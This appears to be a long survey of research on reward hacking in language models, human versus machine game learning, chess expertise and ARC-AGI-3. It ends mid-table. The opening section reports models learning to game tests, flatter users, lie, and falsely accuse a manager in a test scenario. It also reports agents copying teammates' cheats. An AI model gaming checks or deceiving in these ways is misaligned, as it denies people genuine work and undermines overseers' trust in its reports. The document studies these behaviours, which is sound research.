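A language model that learns to cheat in one training environment will later work in software with other checks, and in situations with no check at all. Suppose one of the tests in a coding environment expects a wrong answer, and a model earns reward by writing code that returns it. The model may learn only this exploit, or it may pick up a habit of passing checks without doing the task. Its conduct could also change more broadly, so that it lies to users or helps people cause harm. These possibilities predict different behaviour in new situations:

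| What the model learned | A new check with a different loophole | A situation with nothing to score |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit | Honest work | No change |
| A habit of exploiting | Cheating | No change |
| A broader change in conduct | Probably cheating | Worse conduct |

Researchers also need a control model that gets the same training with the loophole closed, because RL can change a model's conduct for reasons unrelated to cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), one model lied more on an honesty test after RL that rewarded cheating, but ordinary bug-fixing practice also increased its lying.

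### Cheating on new tasks

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant games the way its answers are scored. In one task, the grader scores a thank-you note by counting phrases such as "grateful". Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Reward Hacking without Egregious Misalignment* that the trained models also cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones where the cheating was more serious. Some, but not all, of the models also misbehaved in other ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that training on a control set of similar conversations without the cheating did not produce this wider misbehaviour.

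Other studies that deliberately trained models to cheat found large effects. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training to imitate cheating on tasks with minor harms raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harms from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to carry over.

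*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether gaming spreads between less similar tasks. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy earned no reward. Training on sycophancy raised gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%. A single memorised exploit can't explain this, because flattering a user and passing a faulty test require different tricks.

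Cheating learned through RL in coding environments has spread less consistently. Khursheed and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in environments that all contained loopholes. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new coding problems with contradictory tests, but only slightly on the School of Reward Hacks tasks. They also trained other copies of the model to follow a set of written principles, including one against gaming evaluations. After the same RL, these copies still learned to cheat at coding, but they cheated about half as often as the ordinary model on the School of Reward Hacks tasks.

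Yudelson and colleagues used two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, and a wider range of exploits, which the models had to discover for themselves. The trained models cheated more often in several unfamiliar environments and sometimes found exploits the researchers had not expected. In a maze task, they rarely looked for a way to game the score, but the few times they found one, they used it successfully.

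Yudelson and colleagues conclude that the models learned a set of exploits and a mild inclination to use them. They would expect a general drive for reward to raise cheating fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. But a model with such a drive could also cheat unevenly if it were less able to cheat on some tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating learned on one small task carried over to other coding benchmarks. The rate was lower on the harder benchmark, where cheating is also harder.

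### Conduct where nothing is scored

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave worse in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described it in models that were trained to imitate insecure code and then gave harmful or deceptive answers on other subjects.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating could have the same effect. They taught models about exploits in coding environments from Anthropic's own model training, through either the prompt or extra training on invented documents, and RL then taught the models to use them. According to Yudelson and colleagues, the models became misaligned on all the tests used, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Preventing the cheating stopped the misalignment,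 as did varied safety training or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used three exploits and Anthropic's six tests, with some corrections to the scoring. Their controls had the same RL with the exploits disabled. With the exploits enabled, the models usually learned to cheat, but the wider effects were inconsistent. The table gives rates of misaligned behaviour for the runs in which models learned to cheat after training on invented documents.

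| Model and run | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague test | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

In the Frame Colleague test, the model is a trading assistant that could expand its own role by falsely accusing a human manager of breaking the rules. This test accounts for much of the average in every run. The smaller model's control also became slightly more misaligned, which makes it harder to attribute the misalignment to the cheating.

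Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the exploits in the prompt. Its misalignment score rose as it began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Models trained with the loopholes closed were also less misaligned. This is good evidence that cheating caused the increase in misalignment, at least in this model and environment.

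Yet Yudelson and colleagues found almost no misalignment on Anthropic's six tests, and Khursheed and colleagues found that the most serious kind stayed near zero. Yudelson and colleagues also showed that the same two models could become misaligned by imitating insecure code, so the type of training may matter. Huan and colleagues likewise found in their mathematics experiments that imitation disturbed unrelated skills more than RL did.

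Another difference is that Yudelson and colleagues never told their models that the exploits existed. They suggest that documents about cheating may teach a model to treat many separate exploits as one trait, perhaps one it connects with malice. They also say that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its model to discover exploits without such documents. If the documents are part of the cause, the effect may be weaker in ordinary training. However, Yudelson and colleagues' training may have been too short to produce the effect, or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks were software engineering.

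The effect may also be less reliable than published results suggest. A commenter on the study recalls several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment with RL that failed and were never published.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three environments and found that larger models were less prone to harmful exploitation in some environments and more prone to it in others. They traced the reversal to details such as the role the prompt gave the model and hints that the task could be gamed.

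### Permission to cheat

Jose and Stastny also reproduced Anthropic's finding about giving models permission to cheat. They added a line to the training prompt, which in one version said that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was aligned behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

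Tan and colleagues call this method inoculation prompting. In their simplest demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when that line was removed, but still often used capitals. They then used the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on the School of Reward Hacks data. The model still learned to cheat but showed much less misalignment elsewhere.

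Their explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Imitation training reduces the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example answer. Suppose a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 50% under one that invites cheating. The loss is then about 4.6 with the ordinary prompt and 0.7 with the inviting one. With the inviting prompt, the model needs only a small adjustment to produce the answer, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour under other prompts.

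Experiments with different prompts support this. Telling the model in the prompt that its code often contains subtle errors reduced the wider effects of training on insecure code. A very similar prompt with no mention of errors didn't reduce them.

Permitting cheating during RL could also work by removing the conflict between cheating and following instructions. A model that cheats when told not to may learn to disobey more generally. Yudelson and colleagues tested this by adding a prompt that condemned cheating in extreme terms. Their models soon went back to cheating, but results on wider misalignment tests hardly changed. Breaking an explicit rule was therefore not enough to cause misalignment in these models.

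Permission to cheat seems to reduce misalignment only if it is in the prompt during RL. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable, and afterwards it spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat through RL, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than models given neither the documents nor permission (0.25 to 0.36 across five runs).

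Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened this link instead of breaking it. Documents could also create a new link. After training on documents that associated cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The traits a model picks up when it learns to cheat may therefore depend on what it already associates with cheating.

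Permission doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, though those models also had less misalignment to prevent. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the method is weak when the prompt doesn't bring out the unwanted behaviour during training. Tan and colleagues also found that some treated models behaved well under ordinary prompts but gave misaligned answers when told "You write insecure code".

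### Copying a teammate's cheating

Cheating can also spread among models whose weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and a rule against getting around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

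In one experiment, teams shared a record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams produced these records themselves, so part of the gap could exist because some problems were more tempting than others. When Vaid planted the records, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% rate was probably so high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading the same statement.

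This spread happens through context, the text an agent can read while it works. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, whereas a habit stored in the weights would have survived the change of conversation.

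Agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, as they do in RL, though here acceptance makes cheating more common straight away. But the record also shows agents a method that works. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the code was labelled as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Cheating depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem involved it.

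Responses to cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes how often agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates across 25 scenarios:

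| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan warns, in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that even low rates of cheating add up because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If each chance were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have about a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances ($1 - 0.992^{100}$).

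The rates also depend on the test and on how well it detects cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench found rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. UK AISI, where Golechha and colleagues work, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures as what its detection tool found, not as an absolute claim about any model.

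The wide gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is good evidence that current models behave differently when they can cheat, and their training is a likely reason. But the rates don't show which part of the training matters. A high rate could come from faulty environments or from greater skill at finding exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that training on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at finding exploits they could already find when asked.

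A low rate of cheating doesn't prove that a model's training environments were sound, because other training can reduce cheating. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared two models trained with equal computing power, one with 5% of its RL data replaced by examples designed to reinforce good conduct. That model cheated less and did significantly better on 30 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on 3. But when Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about good conduct into RL that rewarded cheating, their models cheated at coding just as much as without them. Researchers would need copies of a released model saved before and after each stage of training, and a version trained with the loopholes closed, to trace its cheating to its source.

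## How people learn games and how far human skill transfers

Some failures of game-trained systems look worse when compared with human play. A beginner at Go can save stones that KataGo loses, and a person who knows Breakout would probably cope with a few extra lines on the screen. But people and programs have rarely had the same training, so a comparison between them has to account for what each learned beforehand.

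### Hours of practice

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must reach it before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) uses the game to compare people with the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The DQN reached human level on 29 of the games but had particular trouble with Frostbite.

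The deep Q-network (DQN) practised Frostbite for about 924 hours of game time, and its training reused each frame about eight times. A professional games tester practised for about two hours, yet the DQN scored less than a tenth as much. Two later versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they learned slowly. After two hours, the first was below 3.5%, when random play earns about 1.5%, and after 231 hours it was at 46%.

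Two of the researchers watched a two-minute video of an expert and then played the game. Within 20 minutes of practice they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the tester's 4,335. They call this experiment informal. Their scores come from single games, while the tester's is an average over 30, and one of them had scored only 3,510 five minutes before the score reported here.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test with people who had never played their assigned game. They chose two games in which people eventually beat Double DQN, an improved version of the program, and two in which Double DQN beats people. In all four, people took only a few minutes to pass the scores that Double DQN reached after 46 and 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. The human learning curves somewhat overstate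 how well people did, because they show each player's best score so far, which never falls.

In a later study, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, compared 300 people with Double DQN on 90 simpler games. Their measure of learning efficiency multiplies the share of a game's levels that a player wins by the number of levels won per step. For a player who wins $c$ of $n$ levels in $t$ steps, it is

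$$\kappa = \frac{c}{n} \times \frac{c}{t} = \frac{c^2}{nt}$$

In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. A typical person finishes all five levels within about 1,000 steps, which gives an efficiency of 0.005. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had won no more levels after a million steps. Its efficiency over the first 250,000 steps is 0.0000032, more than 1,500 times lower than the typical person's. Across the whole set of games, Double DQN was at least 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and at least 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

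These machine figures describe algorithms from 2015 and 2016 that started each game from random weights. In the 90 games, people usually finished while the programs were still choosing actions at random. The figures don't show how current language models would do in an unfamiliar game, because those models start with a great deal of earlier training.

### What players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed at a game depends on prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, takes a key and opens a door. They also made versions in which particular kinds of knowledge no longer helped, but kept the goal and the shortest route the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

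| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
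| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for saved players time. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. More general assumptions mattered more, such as expecting distinct objects to be worth visiting and similar-looking things to behave alike. When all the visual clues were hidden, people moved almost at random. Their average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since many gave up.

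Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on a smaller version of the game to check whether the altered games were simply harder to see. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference to the agent. Making every platform look different nearly doubled the number of steps it needed, which they attribute to its convolutional network. Such a network treats similar patches of an image alike even when its weights are random, which gives the agent a useful bias before training.

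Familiar pictures explain only part of why people need fewer actions than RL agents to learn a game. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 with strange ones, while the RL agent needed about 4 million with either. The agent therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did with familiar pictures, and still about 600 times as many with strange ones. People still knew about gravity, arrow keys and the conventions of video games, and they may also learn in a better way.

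When Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues blurred the animals in Frostbite, players averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 on the normal screen, a difference that could easily be chance. This result need not contradict Dubey and colleagues, because the water, ice and igloo remained recognisable, and knowledge of real birds is little help in a game where birds push people around. Information about the game itself helped much more. First-game scores averaged 1,848 points for players who read the instruction manual and 1,144 for those who watched someone else play for 86 seconds. The manual contained no play to copy, so its effect suggests that people use such information to work out how the game behaves.

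The 2021 study tested this idea with a program, EMPA, that infers possible rules for a game, plans ways to test them, and uses the rules to plan how to win. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. However, EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, and it searched for rules in the same description language that defines the games. Its results show how much the right prior knowledge can speed up learning, but people may learn differently.

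A reviewer of the article by Lake and colleagues objected that a person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, whereas the DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agree, and their main point is that people never start from scratch. A 20-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 117,000 hours watching objects move and working out what other people want, compared with the DQN's 924 hours of Frostbite. In this respect a person resembles a pretrained language model. Some of the knowledge may also be inborn. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, and Lake and colleagues take no position on how much of this is learned.

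### Memory for chess positions

This long preparation helps people start new games quickly, but expertise in one game remains narrow. In a classic study, *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner did with real positions.

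They explain this by chunking: a master recognises familiar groups of four or five pieces, called chunks, and remembers each group as one item. Short-term memory holds only about five items, for masters as for everyone else, but five chunks can cover 20 or more pieces. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master has to remember single pieces.

Stronger chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gathered 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled more than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. The advantage is about one extra piece per 400 Elo points, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. Many textbooks repeated the claim that masters lose their whole advantage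 on random boards, and Simon helped to correct it with this paper.

The same pattern appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples of experts in fields including music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that may have gone unpublished. Chunks can explain this too, because a scrambled board still contains a few familiar groups by chance, and experts can recognise more of them.

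The chunks also seem to depend on where the pieces stand. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), players remembered mirror images of real positions less well than the originals. Reflection moves the pieces to different squares but preserves nearly all the attacks and defences between them.

Practice can matter more than age within the practised field. Schneider et al. (1993) describe an experiment by Chi in which six experienced chess players aged about ten remembered chess positions better than six adult novices. The adults did somewhat better on a general test of memory span, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

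Some evidence suggests that chess experts' memory advantage extends beyond chess. *Are the advantages of chess expertise on visuo-spatial working-memory capacity domain specific* reports that they also remembered unfamiliar shapes better than novices did, especially when the shapes changed position. Chess may have trained this ability, or people who already had it may have been more likely to become good at chess.

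### Whether chess lessons help with schoolwork

In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that training in one activity helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Their theory, known as the theory of identical elements or common elements, predicts that learning chess will help a good deal with a similar board game and very little with reading. Even within medicine, skill carries over only partly from cardiology to neurology.

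Chess players do score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. To find out whether chess is the cause, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with others. The usual measure of the result is

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean of trained group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

An effect size of 0.34 would lift an average child to about the 63rd percentile of the control group.

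*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarises three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, on chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Control groups in such experiments can be passive, carrying on as usual, or active, taking up some other new activity to allow for the effects of novelty and of expecting to improve.

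| Training | All studies | Passive control | Active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefit of music and working-memory training nearly disappears when the children in the comparison group also do something new (an active control). Working-memory training still improved other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations compared with active controls, as the theory of identical elements predicts. Chess training had the largest overall effect, including 0.38 standard deviations for mathematics, but the only chess study with an active control didn't test mathematics.

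*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two experiments in Italian schools. In the first, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of draughts lessons, and 98 had only their normal lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the average scores, adjusted for age and earlier results, were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for normal lessons. These differences were not significant. In the second experiment, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60, but each group was a single class, so differences between teachers or classes could explain the gaps.

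A much larger British trial compared 1,965 pupils who had 25 to 30 hours of chess lessons with 1,900 who had none. A year after the lessons ended, the groups did equally well in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial could have missed a benefit that faded within the year, but such a benefit would be of little use to a school.

The music result is more disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect of 0.234 where they had reported none. It argues that they left out gains on closely related skills for the music groups but not for the active control groups. The chess experiments involved at most 30 hours of lessons, so they are good evidence against using a short chess course to teach mathematics, but they can't rule out a benefit from thousands of hours.

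### Kind and wicked learning environments

How much people learn from practice also depends on the setting. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful and the situations a person learns from resemble those where the skill will be used. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is missing or misleading, or the later situations are different. Experience there can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

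Chess is a kind learning environment because every game has a clear result and the rules stay the same. But what players learn still depends on their opponents. A player who meets only beginners can learn that an unsound attack works, much as the Connect Four program learned the wrong lessons from its opponent's mistakes.

Hiring is often a wicked learning environment. Suppose a manager hires only candidates with a firm handshake, and 70% of them do well. If 70% of the rejected candidates would also have done well, a firm handshake doesn't predict performance. But the rule seems to work, because the manager never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. Thirty more years of hiring the same way would not reveal the mistake.

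Experience can also mislead when the feedback was sound but the situation has changed. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' assumption would have worked in many other games, much as running right worked for the CoinRun agent until researchers moved the coin. Unlike that agent, the players might have changed their approach after seeing what they had missed.

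### Conditions for a fair comparison

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person or system can do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies this distinction to machines, whose strange mistakes may reflect a deep difference from people or only a superficial one. The Breakout agent that failed when lines crossed the screen played well on redrawn images, so it had kept its competence. KataGo's failure with rings seems deeper, because far more search did not fix it.

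Mistaken ideas about people can also distort comparisons with machines. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". For example, chess masters lose most of their memory advantage on scrambled boards, and few people would conclude that they don't understand chess, yet a critic might treat a language model's illegal moves on such boards as proof that it has only memorised patterns. Remembering a board and choosing a legal move are different tasks, so the critic would need to have people choose moves on the same boards. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes how to carry out the human side of such studies properly.

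A fair comparison should therefore give people and machines the same test, including any strange versions, with the same instructions and demonstrations. It should score both by the same rule and count failures by both. Dubey and colleagues' average for the RL agent covers only the training runs that succeeded, and many people dropped out of the hardest version of their game. The choice of games also matters because a comparison based only on Frostbite would make the DQN look much worse than one based on all 49 games.

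Earlier experience matters when comparing how efficiently a person and a program learn, but not when choosing between them for a job, which depends on how well each performs now. No experiment can give an adult and a newly initialised network the same past, but researchers can narrow the difference by changing a game so that people can use less of what they know, as Dubey and colleagues did, or by giving the program useful knowledge, as with EMPA. To show that a skill transfers, they also need a comparison group that spends the same time on something else, whether the learners are schoolchildren or language models.

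## Testing systems on games they have never seen

A programmer can make a perfect noughts-and-crosses player by writing down the best move for every position. The program has learned nothing and could not adapt to a change in the rules, but it would score the same as an agent that worked out those moves for itself after ten games. A score in a familiar game depends on prior knowledge and practice as well as the ability to learn, so the score alone cannot measure that ability.

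New levels of the same game, as in CoinRun, make memorised moves less useful, but the agent has already practised with the same rules and goal. To test how well a system adapts, researchers have to give it a game whose rules it must discover and measure how much experience it needs.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this idea in the 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises the definition as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, relative to what it already knew and how much experience it had. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar game, the one that started with less relevant knowledge or needed less practice is more intelligent. AlphaZero's skill at chess indicates little intelligence by this definition, because it took 44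 million games to acquire.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Both tests give the solver all the evidence at the start, so neither measures how well it explores.

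### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The screen is a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

The only information in the prompt is that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to find out what each action does, which objects matter and what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

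The designers relied only on knowledge they expected everyone to have, such as that objects persist and can block each other. They left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, which help human players in ordinary video games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

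Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practicing on the public games should help less with the hidden ones than practicing on CoinRun levels helps with new CoinRun levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The selection also favours people, because the foundation revised games that its human testers could not solve but had no such rule for games that AI could not solve.

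### Counting actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. To find $h$, the foundation ranks the people who finished the level by how many actions they used and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. The level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Matching the human baseline scores 100%, and *VISTA* (2026) confirms that using fewer actions can score up to 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25%. Under the formula, an AI that takes 100 actions would score 1%, but the official test stops a run at five times the baseline. The run would therefore end after 50 actions and score zero, because unfinished levels earn no points.

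Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. The score is therefore a poor measure of how many levels a model can finish.

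An ARC-AGI-3 score is also easy to misread as a percentage of human ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Testers who gave up score zero on the levels they didn't reach, while the baseline comes only from those who finished.

Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. Chollet's foundation chose this measure because it penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people. It doesn't measure how efficiently a model uses computing power or money.

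### New games mistaken for old ones

At ARC-AGI-3's launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding agents compared each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the picture.

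In other runs, the models' past training misled them. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout and CoinRun, inferred a whole set of wrong rules from a slight resemblance on the screen, and used up their actions testing those rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 reasoning that the game ls20 might be like Breakout, with bricks at the top, a paddle, and perhaps a ball in the middle. ls20 is unrelated to Breakout, and GPT-5.5 scored zero.

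Early success could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The first level could be finished under either the wrong rule or the correct one, just as CoinRun's training levels rewarded an agent whether it had learned to reach the coin or to run to the right.

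People make such mistakes too, as when all 30 players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment went straight to the princess. The models' larger problem was how they revised their ideas. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In one game it identified the mirrored movement correctly, then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

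ARC Prize collected GPT-5.5's reasoning in separate runs, where it prompted the model to describe its thinking. A model can also mention Breakout without basing its moves on it. The analysis is therefore good evidence that familiar games gave the models wrong ideas, but weaker evidence that those ideas caused the low scores.

Another possible cause is that the models had trouble reading the screen, which they received as a grid of numbers. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by replacing the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games in March, finished every level of all five. The text versions are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout. Finishing a level is also easier than finishing it efficiently. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that perception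 matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same grids when it had better software around it. But that software let the model use Python to analyse its earlier observations, which may have helped it read the grids.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The table shows how leaderboard scores changed during 2026. The two columns give scores for two different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during the test.

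| Result published | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
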